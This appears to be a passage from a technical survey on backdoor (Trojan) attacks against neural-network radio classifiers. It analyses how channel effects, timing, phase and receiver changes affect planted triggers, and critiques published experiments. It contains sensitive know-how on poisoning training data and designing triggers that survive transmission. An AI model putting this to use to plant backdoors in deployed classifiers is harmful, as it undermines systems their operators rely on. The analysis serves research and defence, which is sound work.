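Smoother patterns lose less of their match to a timing error. A pattern that fills only a quarter of the recorded bandwidth changes slowly from sample to sample, so a one-sample error leaves a match of 0.90, and the match falls to zero only at four samples. A pattern that passes through a transmitter's filter is usually smooth in this way, so an instantaneous noise burst in a data file is a poor guide to the timing tolerance of a transmitted trigger.

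A single echo is less harmful than a timing error. Suppose that an echo with half the direct path's amplitude arrives one sample later. For a noise-like pattern, the direct copy still matches the template and the echo adds unrelated values with a quarter of the energy. The match is then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.5^2}}\approx 0.89.$$

An echo as strong as the direct path would lower it to 0.71. If an obstacle blocked the direct path, only the delayed echo would arrive, with the same effect as a one-sample timing error.

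With a smooth pattern, the echo overlaps the direct copy and the two can partly cancel. If the half-strength echo has the opposite phase, the pattern keeps its shape but arrives with roughly half its amplitude and a quarter of its energy. A smooth pattern tolerates timing errors but is more vulnerable to fading.

The same physical echo can be harmless at one sampling rate and harmful at another. RML22's settings list echo delays of up to 5 nanoseconds, while one sample at 30,000 samples a second lasts 33 microseconds. If the settings are correct as printed, these echoes would arrive almost together and act as a single path of varying strength and phase. GNU Radio's channel block takes delays in samples, not seconds, so readers of a simulated experiment need the sampling rate to know what kind of multipath was applied to the trigger.

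### Amplitude distortion

Phase and frequency errors rotate the IQ points around the origin but don't change their distances from it. An amplitude-distortion trigger therefore survives these errors, which do the most damage to triggers made of rotations or fixed patterns. Starting the segment late also does little harm, because the distortion affects the whole signal.

An amplifier whose loss of output grows with the cube of the input amplitude changes the relative spacing of QAM16's points. If it reduces the amplitude of the corner points by 10%, it reduces that of the middle ring by 5.6% and that of the inner points by 1.1%. The corners are then 2.73 times as far from the centre as the inner points, instead of three times. Neither a constant channel gain nor RadioML's scaling of every segment to the same energy changes this ratio. With BPSK or 8PSK, though, all the points are equally far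 from the centre, so the amplifier reduces their amplitudes by the same proportion and the scaling reverses this. Only the curves between the points still show the distortion.

Echoes are a much bigger problem. If an echo of half amplitude arrives one symbol later, a corner point at distance 3 can end up anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, depending on the previous symbol. The classifier would have to detect a 10% distortion among changes of up to 50%. A network might do this by combining many samples, but nothing in this calculation suggests that a short segment would be enough.

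The result also depends on whether the experimenter adds the distortion before or after the channel. Suppose the amplifier turns an amplitude a into a − 0.1a³, two successive symbols both have amplitude 1, and a half-strength echo of the first arrives in phase with the second. If the transmitter distorts the signal, the receiver gets 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. If the experimenter applies the same distortion to a recording of the undistorted signal, the sum of 1.5 becomes 1.16. An experiment that distorts recordings therefore tests a different trigger from the one a transmitter would send.

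### The noise budget

Noise affects the three triggers differently, and the calculation is simplest for an added pattern. A matching template adds up the pattern's contributions in step, while the noise contributions mostly cancel. What counts is the pattern's total energy compared with the average noise energy in one sample, called the noise level here:

$$\frac{\text{trigger energy}}{\text{noise level}}=K\times s\times \text{SNR},$$

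where K is the number of samples in the segment, s is the trigger's share of the signal power, averaged over the segment, and the SNR is a plain ratio rather than decibels.

Tang and colleagues' triggers provide two realistic values of s. Their modulation trigger had 1.2% of the signal's power over 1,024 samples. At an SNR of 10 dB, a ratio of 10, this gives 1,024 × 0.012 × 10 = 123, or about 21 dB above the noise level. Their emitter trigger had 0.24% over 128 samples, which gives 3.1, or about 5 dB, at the same SNR. Both triggers have far less energy than the total noise in their segments, and stand out only because the template matches their shape.

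Suppose that the classifier reports a trigger whenever the template's score exceeds half of what a perfectly aligned, noise-free trigger would score. With noise as the only disturbance, the results at 10 dB are:

| Trigger | Energy relative to noise level | Recognised if aligned | Recognised at a random phase | False alarms without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of signal power, 1,024 samples | 21 dB | Almost 100% | 33% | Almost 0% |
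| 0.24% of signal power, 128 samples | 5 dB | 89% | 31% | 11% |

A random phase reduces the success rate of both triggers to about one in three. Noise barely affects this rate for the stronger trigger. The score stays above the threshold when the phase error is less than 60° in either direction, a range that covers a third of the circle.

As a rough rule, alignment matters more than noise once the trigger's total energy is at least ten times the noise level. At that point, noise alone causes errors in only about 1% of cases. The longer trigger reaches that level at any SNR above about −1 dB, but the shorter one needs about 15 dB. At 0 dB, even a perfectly aligned shorter trigger is recognised only 65% of the time, with 35% false alarms.

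These figures do not account for the signal that carries the trigger. At 10 dB, that signal has ten times the power of the noise, and a simple template cannot tell the signal's random variations from noise. If successive signal samples were unrelated, the template would recognise the shorter trigger only 65% of the time at 10 dB too, with 35% false alarms, and removing the noise altogether would hardly help. Yet Tang and colleagues measured success rates above 99% with this trigger on their recordings, so their network must have used more than one simple template. It may have detected abrupt jumps between samples that a filtered radio signal would not normally contain. If so, the success rate might drop once the trigger passes through a transmitter's smoothing filter, even at close range with little noise.

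The amplifier example changes the signal much less. After scaling to equal energy, compressing the corners of QAM16 by 10% changes the signal by only about 0.08% of its energy, counting just the sixteen constellation positions. Over 128 samples at 10 dB, this change is about equal to the noise level, even for a detector that knew the undistorted signal. An amplitude trigger would need longer segments, heavier distortion or a signal with higher peaks.

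### Training on varied channels

A network trained on the trigger under many channel conditions need not rely on a single template. For an added pattern, two templates a quarter turn apart are enough to handle an unknown phase φ. Their scores are proportional to cos φ and sin φ, and since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the sum of the squared scores is the same at every phase. Networks can approximate this calculation, so the one-in-three figure is not an upper limit for a network trained on varied phases.

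Using two templates instead of one makes it more likely that noise will match a template by chance. For the shorter trigger at 10 dB, the error rate would rise from about 11% with a known phase to about 19% with an unknown one, which is still far better than a fixed template would do at a random phase. More templates could cover timing errors, frequency offsets and common echoes, but each would increase the chance of a false alarm. The longer trigger has plenty of spare energy to offset this, but the shorter one has very little.

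The victim may unknowingly supply the variation in the trigger. Engineers often train on altered copies of their recordings so that a classifier will cope with new conditions. Perenda, Bovet and colleagues (2024), in *Channel and Hardware Impairment Data Augmentation for Robust Modulation Classification*, use rotation and added noise, among other changes, to enlarge a small set of labelled signals. If the set contains poisoned segments, the training program rotates their triggers too. Rotation through the full circle would erase a constant-rotation trigger, leaving only some wrong labels. An added pattern would appear at many phases with the same false label, giving the network the variety it needs to learn to recognise the pattern at any phase.

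The effect on a trigger depends on where in the signal's path these changes enter. GENESYS Lab's *MATLAB Simulated Datasets for Channel-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* describes one method for signals that have not yet passed through a channel and another for recordings already received. If the trigger is in the transmitted signal, the first method can pass it through many separate channels. The second can only add another channel to the one already in the recording. If someone inserted the trigger into the recording, the signal has passed through both channels but the trigger through only the second, a combination no transmitter would produce.

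Simulation can test how much such training helps if it includes the effects that matter. GNU Radio's *Channel Model Blocks* describes a basic channel with settings for noise, frequency offset, timing and fixed echoes, and a separate model of hardware faults that includes amplifier distortion. The basic channel has no separate setting for carrier phase, so a tester has to add a random phase to each segment, for instance by multiplying all its samples by the same randomly chosen $e^{j\phi}$. Without this step, a trigger that rotates the signal by a constant phase would seem to survive the channel perfectly.

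## Triggers sent by a transmitter: what has been tested

Trojan experiments differ in how much of the path from an attacker's transmitter to the classifier the trigger passes through. A five-level scale makes them easier to compare.

| Rung | What acts on the trigger | Trojan experiments on modulation or emitter classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Edited recordings | Nothing; software adds it to received samples | Davaslioglu and Sagduyu; Huang and colleagues; Tang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; the testing stage of *Physical Backdoor Attack* |
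| Simulated channel | A software model of the transmitter, channel and receiver | The training stage of *Physical Backdoor Attack*; both stages of Salmi and Bogucka's explanation-guided attack |
| Cable | A real transmitter and receiver, without echoes | None known |
| Laboratory radio link | The same, plus antennas and indoor echoes | None known |
| Outdoor link | The same, plus distance, movement and other people's signals | None known |

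An experiment's rung depends on the trigger's path, so Tang's and Zhao's experiments belong on the bottom rung even though they used recordings of real radios. When training and testing are on different rungs, the lower one limits what the result can prove.

Paper titles are an unreliable guide to what was tested and how. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, modelled the channel mathematically, as Rayleigh fading with path loss and shadowing. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* did use real transmissions, but its "backdoor" involves no trained trigger, so it does not count as a test of a Trojan trigger.

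A higher rung also doesn't guarantee harder conditions. Two laboratory radios that share a clock have no carrier frequency offset, while a simulation can include a large one.

### Amplifier distortion as a trigger

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* proposes making the trigger in the transmitter's power amplifier. Salmi and Bogucka used OFDM signals, which suit an amplitude trigger because many carriers sometimes peak together, and their sum then exceeds what the amplifier can deliver. Each simulated OFDM symbol adds 128 carriers to give 128 samples, then repeats 32 of them at the front, for a total of 160.

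The simulated amplifier has a sharp limit, A:

$$f_{\text{PA}}(s)=\begin{cases}s, & |s|<A\\[2pt] A\,s/|s|, & |s|\ge A.\end{cases}$$

Clipping reduces any sample with an amplitude above A to A, without changing its phase, and leaves smaller samples unchanged. Salmi and Bogucka set A to about 1.41 times the root-mean-square amplitude, or 3 dB above the average signal power.

The attacker picks some of the symbols meant for the training set and looks for samples just below the limit, with amplitudes between 0.9A and A. He raises these to slightly above A, and the amplifier clips them back to A. A sample that would have left the transmitter at 0.93A therefore leaves at A. The attacker also changes the labels to the target modulation. (As printed, the formula adds the increase to the I value alone, which would not lift most samples over the limit. The text makes clear that all of them are supposed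 to exceed it.)

Both altered and unaltered symbols then pass through a simulated fading channel with a phase offset and noise. The simulated receiver tries to cancel the clipping distortion before the network trains on the result. This step is slightly odd because such cancellation normally involves deciding which symbols were sent and recomputing the distortion, so the receiver would already need to know the modulation.

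The trigger is very small. The amplitudes of an OFDM signal carrying random data follow a known distribution, so by calculation about 6% of samples, or ten per symbol, lie between 0.9A and A. Raising them all to A changes the signal by about 0.05% of its energy.

The amplifier also contributes less than the attack's name suggests. With a perfectly sharp limit, it only removes the raised samples' slight excess above A, so an attacker could get the same waveform by sending those samples at exactly A. Real amplifiers compress gradually, and their output can depend on earlier samples, so a hardware version would produce a different trigger.

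Salmi and Bogucka simulated 10,000 OFDM symbols in 11 modulations. With 5% of the symbols poisoned, the attack's success rate was about 95% at 8 dB and stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, while clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of an untampered network's. The modulations are the same as in O'Shea's 2016 experiments. They include analogue AM and FM, and Salmi and Bogucka do not explain how these two would fit onto OFDM carriers.

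### Whether the test was physical

The training stage supports the word "physical", at least within a simulation, because the altered signal passes through the amplifier and the channel. The testing stage does not. There the attacker treats the amplifier's distortion as unknown and trains a second neural network to imitate the amplifier. He runs the original and altered training symbols through this imitation and subtracts one output from the other. The differences are his estimated triggers. The program then picks one at random for each of 1,000 test symbols and adds it:

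$$x^*_{\text{test}}=x_{\text{test}}+\hat{\xi}.$$

The paper describes this as transmitting the trigger at the same time as a legitimate signal. A separate transmission would reach the receiver with its own strength, phase, delay and echoes, which the equation leaves out. The paper bases its claim that the trigger is immune to fading on the 2019 rotation attack, but that attack's trigger was not tested under fading and was not an added pattern.

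The trigger also changes between training and testing. In training, the raised samples are those already near the limit, and each keeps its phase. In testing, the added pattern comes from a different symbol. Its ten or so changes fall on samples of any amplitude, in directions unrelated to the samples' phases, so they reduce amplitudes about as often as they increase them. A network that had learned to detect an excess of samples at the limit would therefore not detect one in testing.

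The success rates in heavy noise are hard to explain too. Suppose the trigger's energy is R times the noise level, the average noise energy in one sample. Even a detector with perfect knowledge of the signal and the trigger could reach a success rate S only by giving the target label to at least a share F of clean signals from other classes:

$$F=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\sqrt{2R}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the trigger as described, R is about 0.5 at 8 dB and 0.013 at −8 dB. A success rate of 95% at 8 dB would then mean that at least 73% of those clean signals also got the target label, and 92% at −8 dB would mean at least 89%. With 11 equally common modulations, clean accuracy could not exceed about 33% and 19% respectively. Salmi and Bogucka describe clean accuracy as high.

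The added trigger may have been stronger than the one described. To reach 92% at −8 dB while mislabelling only 9% of clean signals, it would need about 15% of the signal's energy, nearly 300 times as much as the described trigger. The attacker computes the trigger as a tiny difference between two estimates, so errors in the imitation amplifier could have made it larger. Alternatively, the network may have defaulted to the most common label in heavy noise, as it could have done in the 2019 experiment. The paper does not report the share of clean signals given the target label, which would help distinguish these explanations.

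A better test would need little new software, because the simulation already alters training symbols before the amplifier and sends them through the channel. It could do the same with test symbols. Until someone runs that test, the 95% is best read as the success rate of an added pattern that had not passed through a channel, against a network trained on a different distortion.

### A trigger placed by an explanation method

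Salmi and Bogucka's explanation-guided attack is closer to a transmitted one. The attacker again alters signals before transmission and relabels them, but here the triggered test signals also pass through the simulated transmitter, channel and receiver.

To choose where to put the trigger, the attacker divides each 640-sample OFDM symbol into windows of 32 or 64 samples and uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to estimate how much each window affects the network's probability for the target modulation. The attacker replaces a random selection of windows with windows from other signals and records this probability with and without the window being scored. The window's score is the average change over 100 such comparisons. The attacker then averages the scores over many symbols and puts the trigger in the one or two windows with the highest averages.

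Before scoring, the program rotates each window so that the average of its samples points along the positive I axis. This removes arbitrary phase differences that could influence the choice.

The trigger is a mixture of two patterns taken from the target modulation's windows, the median window and the first principal component (the direction in which the windows vary most). The trigger's strength ranges from 24 to 15 dB below the signal's level in the window.

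The median probably contains little information about the target modulation. If every carrier holds random data, the samples have nothing in common except the rotation that lined up their averages, so their median is close to a constant. Adding a constant to the signal adds a short burst of plain carrier tone, whichever modulation the attacker chose. Salmi and Bogucka do not test a constant burst, or the same trigger in a low-scoring window, so it is unclear how much the explanation method contributes.

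The attacker's knowledge is also unclear. He supposedly has the training data but knows nothing about the classifier. However, computing the scores requires the outputs of a trained network, and he must poison the data before the victim trains one. He could train a substitute network, as in Zhao's attack on fingerprints, but the paper does not describe one.

The simulation covers much of the path, including the random phases, three-path fading with delays of up to four samples, and an amplifier that saturates gradually. The researchers collected 100,000 examples and used 80% for training. Against a convolutional network, the trigger succeeded in 68.7% of cases at −16 dB, 70.6% at −4 dB, 79.4% at 8 dB and 80.3% at 16 dB. Results were similar for a plain multilayer network and a recurrent one, which processes the samples in sequence.

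The success rate of about 80% under a random phase is much higher than the one-in-three rate calculated for a single fixed template, as expected if a network can learn a trigger at many phases when the training signals contain them. The rate levels off at high SNR, which suggests that something other than noise causes the remaining failures, perhaps fading or variation in the signal itself.

The result at −16 dB calls for more caution. The simulation groups 14 OFDM symbols into one transmission interval. If the network receives all 14, and the strongest trigger fills two 64-sample windows in each, the trigger's total energy is about 1.4 times the noise level. By the formula above, a detector with perfect information could reach 68.7% only by also giving the target label to about 11% of clean signals. A network given neither the data nor the phases should do considerably worse, so part of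 the success may again come from a tendency to assign the target label in heavy noise.

The published set-up includes no carrier frequency offset or timing error. Because the windows have fixed positions within the OFDM symbol, the receiver also needs the start time of each symbol.

### A trigger from a separate transmitter

A trigger sent by a different transmitter travels over its own channel and has to arrive at the right moment. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues simulated this for a different kind of receiver in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026). Two transmitters send compressed descriptions of images at the same time, and neural networks at the receiver reconstruct and classify the images. The attacker wants the receiver to assign a chosen label to one transmitter's images.

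The received signal includes the term h_t x_t, where x_t is the trigger waveform and h_t is a random complex number that sets its strength and phase on arrival. The waveform stays the same in training and testing. Sagduyu and colleagues do not say how often the simulation draws a new h_t, which determines how much the received trigger varies across the network's inputs. Because h_t is a single number, the simulation also leaves out echoes.

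The attack worked well when the trigger arrived with the same delay in testing as in training. When the delays differed, success fell to roughly the level of random guessing, which agrees with the calculated effect of a timing error on a noise-like waveform. Training with random delays largely solved the problem. With a range of 5 possible delays, the attack kept 94.6% of its aligned success rate, and with 10 it kept 91.5%. The attacker needs some influence over the training data to vary the delay, but does not need to control it precisely afterwards.

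A third party who adds a trigger to another transmitter's packet must first detect the packet. Ma and colleagues studied this problem for adversarial waveforms against LoRa fingerprinting. Their attacker listens to the first two of a packet's eight identical opening sections, then starts to transmit after a further delay of up to a millisecond. The delayed waveform worked less well than one covering the whole packet but better than one sent without synchronisation, and extra power made up much of the loss. The researchers added the waveforms to stored recordings, so they tested late arrival but not the other effects of the radio path. Extra power would not help a trojan trigger confined to the start of a packet, because the trigger would arrive too late.

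### A live trojan trial with radar

The closest live experiment uses a radar that recognises hand movements. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a piece of aluminium, two or four inches square, taped to the attacker's body. The radar operates at 76–81 GHz and distinguishes six movements, such as pushing and pulling. The attacker contributes falsely labelled training data in which some frames were recorded with the aluminium in place.

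The researchers collected the ordinary training data in a dormitory hallway and carried out the attack in a classroom. With the best position and choice of frames, 84% of triggered movements got the target label, and hiding the metal under clothing reduced this only to 82%. The success rate was roughly 60–70% when the true and target movements followed different paths, such as a push labelled as a swipe to the right. These tests used an injection rate of 40%, far above the poisoning rates in most radio experiments.

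The trial shows that a physical object can trigger a trojan over a real radio path and in a different room. But it avoids the phase and frequency problems that modulation and emitter classifiers face. The radar compares each echo with the signal it is transmitting, so there is no mismatch between separate oscillators. The network's input is also maps of distance and angle instead of raw IQ samples, so small phase shifts matter much less.

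### Adversarial examples sent by radio

Researchers have used real transmissions to attack modulation classifiers whose training they had not altered. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, computed waveforms that lead a trained classifier to mislabel almost any signal, or any signal of one modulation. They sent signals with and without these waveforms at 5 GHz between two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet apart.

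The radio link weakened the attack only slightly. At 4 feet, accuracy was 3.7% lower than in simulation on signals carrying the waveform and 5.4% lower on clean signals. Across the later positions, including one without a direct line of sight, the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy fell by less than 1% more. Neither noise of the same strength nor the same waveform with its samples shuffled did much harm to the classifier, so the effect came from the waveform's shape.

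Sandler and colleagues had to rotate the training signals by random phase angles to make the classifier work over the air, and rotate them again while computing the attack waveform to make the attack work. A trojan trigger that has appeared at only one phase would probably also have difficulty working over the air.

A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, so the experiment avoided frequency offset. A mismatch of two parts per million would have rotated the phase by just over a full turn during a 1,024-sample segment at 10 million samples a second, and the waveform might have failed.

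In another test, one radio sent the waveform while the other sent and received the ordinary signal through separate antennas. The delay between the two transmissions was random, but the attack was only moderately less effective. Sandler and colleagues had optimised the waveform to work on arbitrary signals, so it did not depend on exact alignment. The result does not show that a trojan trigger trained at one fixed position would also tolerate a random delay.

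The intended receiver could still decode the message with few extra errors. When the waveform was 14 dB weaker than the signal, it raised the bit error rate by less than one percentage point compared with equally strong noise. But successful decoding does not show that the classifier received a clean signal. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019) points out that channel effects that a good receiver corrects can remain in the samples that reach a classifier, and can change its label for both ordinary and attacked signals.

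These results do not transfer directly to trojans, partly because the transmitted attacks aimed for any wrong label, which is easier than producing the specific label a trojan attacker may need, such as 8PSK or radio B. When Sandler and colleagues tried in simulation to obtain a chosen label, the reusable waveforms did badly and pushed most signals towards a few labels. In Ma's experiments, a strong universal waveform likewise made the classifier attribute every packet to the same device.

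Access to training can make a trojan attacker's task easier, because he can teach the network to respond to the trigger as it arrives at the receiver. To do this, he needs training examples that include the trigger in that form. If he edits a clean digital pattern into recordings and later transmits the pattern, the network may never have been trained on the version that comes out of the receiver.

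## When the place, the day or the receiver changes

An attacker may have taught a network to recognise a trigger as one receiver records it, but the recorded trigger changes when someone moves the transmitter, a radio warms up, or the owner replaces the receiver. The genuine fingerprint changes too, so emitter classifiers often fail even without an attacker. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) lists six influences on the received waveform: the transmitter, receiver, channel, distance, collection time and environment. An emitter classifier should respond only to the transmitter.

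A trojan test in a new setting can therefore go wrong because the trigger arrives in a form the network does not recognise, or because the network mislabels the signal whether or not it carries a trigger.

### Three causes that experiments tend to mix

Moving a radio changes the echoes and the signal strength. If each transmitter had its own spot during training, the network may have learned to tell the transmitters apart by their echoes. ORACLE's 99% accuracy held only while the surroundings stayed the same.

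Over time, people and furniture move, which changes the channel, and the radios' oscillators and amplifiers drift with temperature. A test on another day usually includes both effects, so a drop in accuracy does not show which one caused it.

A change of receiver affects every transmitter at once. *Mitigating Receiver Impact on Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification via Domain Adaptation* gives the example of a classifier that works well until its receiver breaks down and the owner replaces it. Accuracy then drops dramatically, even though the transmitters are the same, because the new receiver has its own hardware imperfections.

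Frequency offset is the simplest case. Suppose the first receiver measures an offset of 800 Hz for radio A and 2,000 Hz for radio B. A replacement receiver whose oscillator runs 1,200 Hz lower will measure 2,000 Hz for radio A and 3,200 Hz for radio B. A network that relied on the offset would always label radio A as radio B.

IQ imbalance behaves similarly. A transmitter with this fault sends μs + νs*, the intended signal plus a faint mirror image. The receiver distorts whatever arrives in the same way, with its own numbers μ_R and ν_R. Without the channel and noise, the recording is

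$$r=(\mu_R\,\mu+\nu_R\,\nu^*)\,s+(\mu_R\,\nu+\nu_R\,\mu^*)\,s^*.$$

In a good radio, μ and μ_R are close to 1 and ν and ν_R are close to 0, so the mirror image has a relative amplitude of about ν + ν_R. The recording contains only this sum. If radio A has ν = 0.01, radio B has ν = 0.02 and the first receiver has ν_R = 0.005, the network learns 0.015 for radio A and 0.025 for radio B. On a second receiver with ν_R = 0.015, radio A produces 0.025, the value the network learned for radio B.

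The place also affects this sum. If the path between the radios shifts the phase by 90°, the two contributions subtract instead of adding. Depending on the phase, radio A's mirror image on the second receiver could have any amplitude from 0.005 to 0.025. This is one reason to treat channel and receiver effects as coupled, as *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* does.

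An experimenter could isolate the receiver's effect by splitting the signal from one antenna between two receivers. Receivers with separate antennas record different echoes of the same transmission.

### How much accuracy is lost

*Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) cites an earlier measurement showing that a small variation in receiver faults can reduce accuracy by about 20%, and tests a method designed to prevent this loss. The network learned to identify six transmitters from 800 examples of each per training receiver, and was then tested on receivers it had never encountered. Accuracy averaged 73.54% with three training receivers and 76.62% with a set of four.

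These are the best results among the methods compared, on recordings from a single day. Guessing would give 17% accuracy, so much of the fingerprint evidently survives the change of receiver, but about one signal in four is still attributed to the wrong transmitter. A network trained in the ordinary way confused several transmitters with each other. The receivers' names look like grid positions, so the test probably changed the place as well as the receiver.

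*CrossRF* (2025) reports much better figures for moves between numbered channels, which appear to be frequency channels. After adaptation, its network reached 99.03% accuracy on a move from channel 3 to channel 4, and 87.57% on a move from channels 1 and 3 to channels 2 and 4. The adaptation consisted of further training with signals from the new channel until the network produced similar features for the old and new channels. The high accuracy suggests that the fingerprint was still present in the new recordings, but in a form the original network hadn't learned to recognize. These figures don't measure how well a classifier would work if its owner moved it without retraining.

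A classifier can lose accuracy in much less than a day. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, the network that mistook radio 4 for radio 3 had lost much of its accuracy within two hours. The transmitters had also moved by then, so the drop could be due to the elapsed time, the move or both.

### The trigger may fail, or outlast the fingerprint

A new setting can spoil a trigger by changing the signal's phase, frequency, timing or echoes, as calculated earlier. But the fingerprint is much weaker than the trigger, so a change that ruins the fingerprint may hardly affect the trigger.

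The replacement receiver above added an extra frequency offset of 1,200 Hz, which was enough to make radio A look like radio B but has less effect on a trigger. Over 128 samples at a million samples a second, the offset rotates the trigger's phase by 55°. If the trigger was aligned at the first sample, it still matches its template at 0.85. The new receiver's IQ imbalance adds a mirror image with 1.5% of the trigger's amplitude, which leaves the match above 0.999. Yet the change of receiver raised radio A's own mirror image from 0.015 to 0.025, the value the network had learned for radio B.

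A change of place can have the opposite effect. If an obstacle blocks the direct path and a noise-like trigger arrives a sample late, a single template no longer matches it, but a fingerprint such as frequency offset survives the delay. Neither outcome is certain, and a network trained on varied conditions could tolerate more of these changes.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Low-Earth Orbit Satellite Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a trigger can keep working when the signals around it change. The classifier identifies 50 transmitters on ten Iridium satellites from segments of 100 samples. The attacker obtains the trained network but no satellite recordings, so he retrains it on WiFi signals. One part of the training loss keeps the network's outputs on ordinary WiFi signals close to the original outputs, and the other rewards the target label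 whenever the first few samples contain a burst of noise. The researchers then added the same burst to satellite signals.

| How the attacker planted the trojan | Trigger length | Clean accuracy on satellites | Attack success on satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | – | 98.56% | – |
| Poisoned 1% of the satellite data | 5 samples | 98.27% | 79.49% |
| Poisoned 1% of the satellite data | 10 samples | 98.53% | 95.55% |
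| Retrained the network on WiFi data | 5 samples | 90.30% | 77.10% |
| Retrained the network on WiFi data | 10 samples | 87.42% | 85.08% |

A random guess would hit the target 2% of the time. The shorter trigger did almost as well after training on WiFi as after training on satellite signals, although the WiFi attack also differs in letting the attacker choose the loss. Retraining damaged the genuine fingerprints more than the shorter trigger's success. The network had evidently learned to respond to the burst largely regardless of the signal carrying it.

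The experiment does not test distortion, because the trigger never changed. Software rescaled each segment to values between 0 and 1, then added the burst to the same opening samples. A real transmitter could not control so exactly what the burst looks like after the receiver filters and rescales the signal.

The satellite study also tested prototypical networks, which are designed to handle new devices and domain shift. They average the features of a few labelled examples from each transmitter and compare each new signal with those averages. With five examples per transmitter, 1% of the training data poisoned and a ten-sample trigger, the attack succeeded 85.55% of the time and clean accuracy was 98.89%. With one example per transmitter, 0.1% poisoned and a five-sample trigger, the attack succeeded 2.62% of the time, about the level of guessing. These classifiers can therefore still carry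 a trojan, though their design may weaken the attack.

The journal version of the explanation-guided attack by Zhao and colleagues includes a domain-shift case for WiFi and LoRa fingerprints, but its abstract doesn't give the change, the clean accuracy or the attack's success. What such a result shows depends on where the trigger enters. If the researchers add it to recordings made in the new setting, only the fingerprint has shifted, and the test shows whether the trigger still works despite that shift. If a radio sends the trigger in the new setting, the test also shows whether the trigger withstands distortion during transmission.

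The same distinction applies to the office test of trojaned encoders. Zhao and colleagues report high success at all three positions but do not say whether they trained the final classifier at one position and tested it at another. If they trained it separately at each position, the test compares signal quality and involves no domain shift. They note that they did not control antenna orientation.

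### Four radios and an outsider

Domain shift can also cause an ordinary network to make errors that look deliberate. In their 2025 experiments with the four radios mentioned above, Cao, Adhikari and colleagues found that a network in a new setting often mislabels nearly all of one device's signals as coming from one other device, with high confidence, rather than scattering its errors. They call this an exploitable backdoor.

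The researchers used six software radios of one model at 5.78 GHz. Four were authorised transmitters, one was the access point that identified them, and one belonged to an outsider, Eve, about two metres from the access point. All six were indoors, up to 18 metres apart, with no direct path between them. Eve could listen and transmit, but the researchers ruled out any tampering with the training data.

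On the first day, the transmitters sent WiFi-style frames with random contents. The access point recorded them for training, then recorded them again two hours later from other positions. The network was a conventional convolutional design with 256-sample segments. It mistook radio 4 for radio 3 almost every time on the second recording.

Cao and colleagues tested the network on recordings that Eve's own receiver had made during the training session, and counted 95.96% as successful impersonations. They call this a replay attack, in which Eve records the radios and later transmits the recordings. However, they do not describe transmitting anything, and the attack data are Eve's original recordings. A real replay would add the faults of Eve's transmitter, another channel and the access point's receiver. The test as described shows how the network labels familiar radios through an unfamiliar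 receiver.

The 95.96% is also hard to interpret. The network could only label a signal as one of four authorised devices, so the success rate for passing as any authorised device should have been 100%. Perhaps the figure counts recordings labelled as the radio that Eve had recorded. In that case the network mostly identified the transmitters correctly, which would be evidence that it generalises well to a new receiver.

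### Why the errors settle on one label

Earlier researchers had attributed consistent errors to pairs of transmitters sending signals over similar channels. Cao and colleagues compared the channels in the training, test and attack recordings and found correlations well below 0.5. They conclude that the errors occur because the network fails to generalise.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which feature misled the network. They explain part of the behaviour by suggesting that signals in one laboratory reach a fixed receiver by a few common paths, which the network learns. The sampling rate makes this doubtful. At the stated 192,000 samples a second, a radio wave travels more than 1.5 km between samples, so echoes whose path lengths differ by 30 metres would merge into a single path, as the short delays in RML22 do.

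Oscillator drift could explain a consistent error more simply. At 5.78 GHz, a drift of a tenth of a part per million changes the frequency offset by 578 Hz, which rotates the phase by 277° over one 1.3-millisecond segment. If radio 4 had drifted to roughly the offset radio 3 had during training, the network would have labelled almost all of radio 4's signals as radio 3's, as in the example of the replacement receiver. The study does not report the offsets, so this is a guess, but the original recordings could settle it.

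Data preparation may also have contributed. Cao and colleagues rescaled each device's samples using statistics from that device alone. An access point could not do this in practice, because the rescaling requires the transmitter's identity, which the classifier is supposed to determine.

### A familiar frame that behaves like a trigger

On the second day, the authorised radios repeatedly sent the same frame. Accuracy was still high two hours later. The text attributes this to robustness across both time and place, although the list of data sets gives the same location for training and testing.

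Eve then sent signals from her own radio, whose fingerprint the network had never learned. The frame she chose made a large difference:

| Eve's transmission | Labelled radio 1 | Labelled radio 2 | Labelled radio 3 | Labelled radio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repeated frame | 1.86% | 0% | 0.09% | 98.06% |
| Frames with random contents | 13.8% | 0.49% | 48.03% | 37.68% |

The network had to choose an authorised label in both cases, so the distribution of labels is the informative result. With the familiar frame, the network labelled almost every signal as radio 4. Cao and colleagues infer that it had mixed the radios' fingerprints with the frame's pattern and with features of the receiver's surroundings.

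They also tried rejecting any signal for which the network's highest probability was below 0.95. This rejected 21.19% of Eve's signals with one kind of frame and 5.13% with the other, though the table and the text match these figures to opposite kinds of frame. Either way, the network accepted at least 78% of her signals as coming from an authorised radio. High confidence is poor evidence that a label is right when the signal lies outside the training conditions.

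### How this differs from a planted trojan

In a planted trojan, the attacker chooses a feature and a label and arranges the training so that the network connects them. Nobody arranged for Eve's radio to pass as radio 4. All the training signals were genuine and correctly labelled, and all four authorised radios had sent the repeated frame, so the labels did not tie that frame to any one radio. Eve would have to find out by trial which label she got, and that label might change after the owner retrained the network or replaced the receiver.

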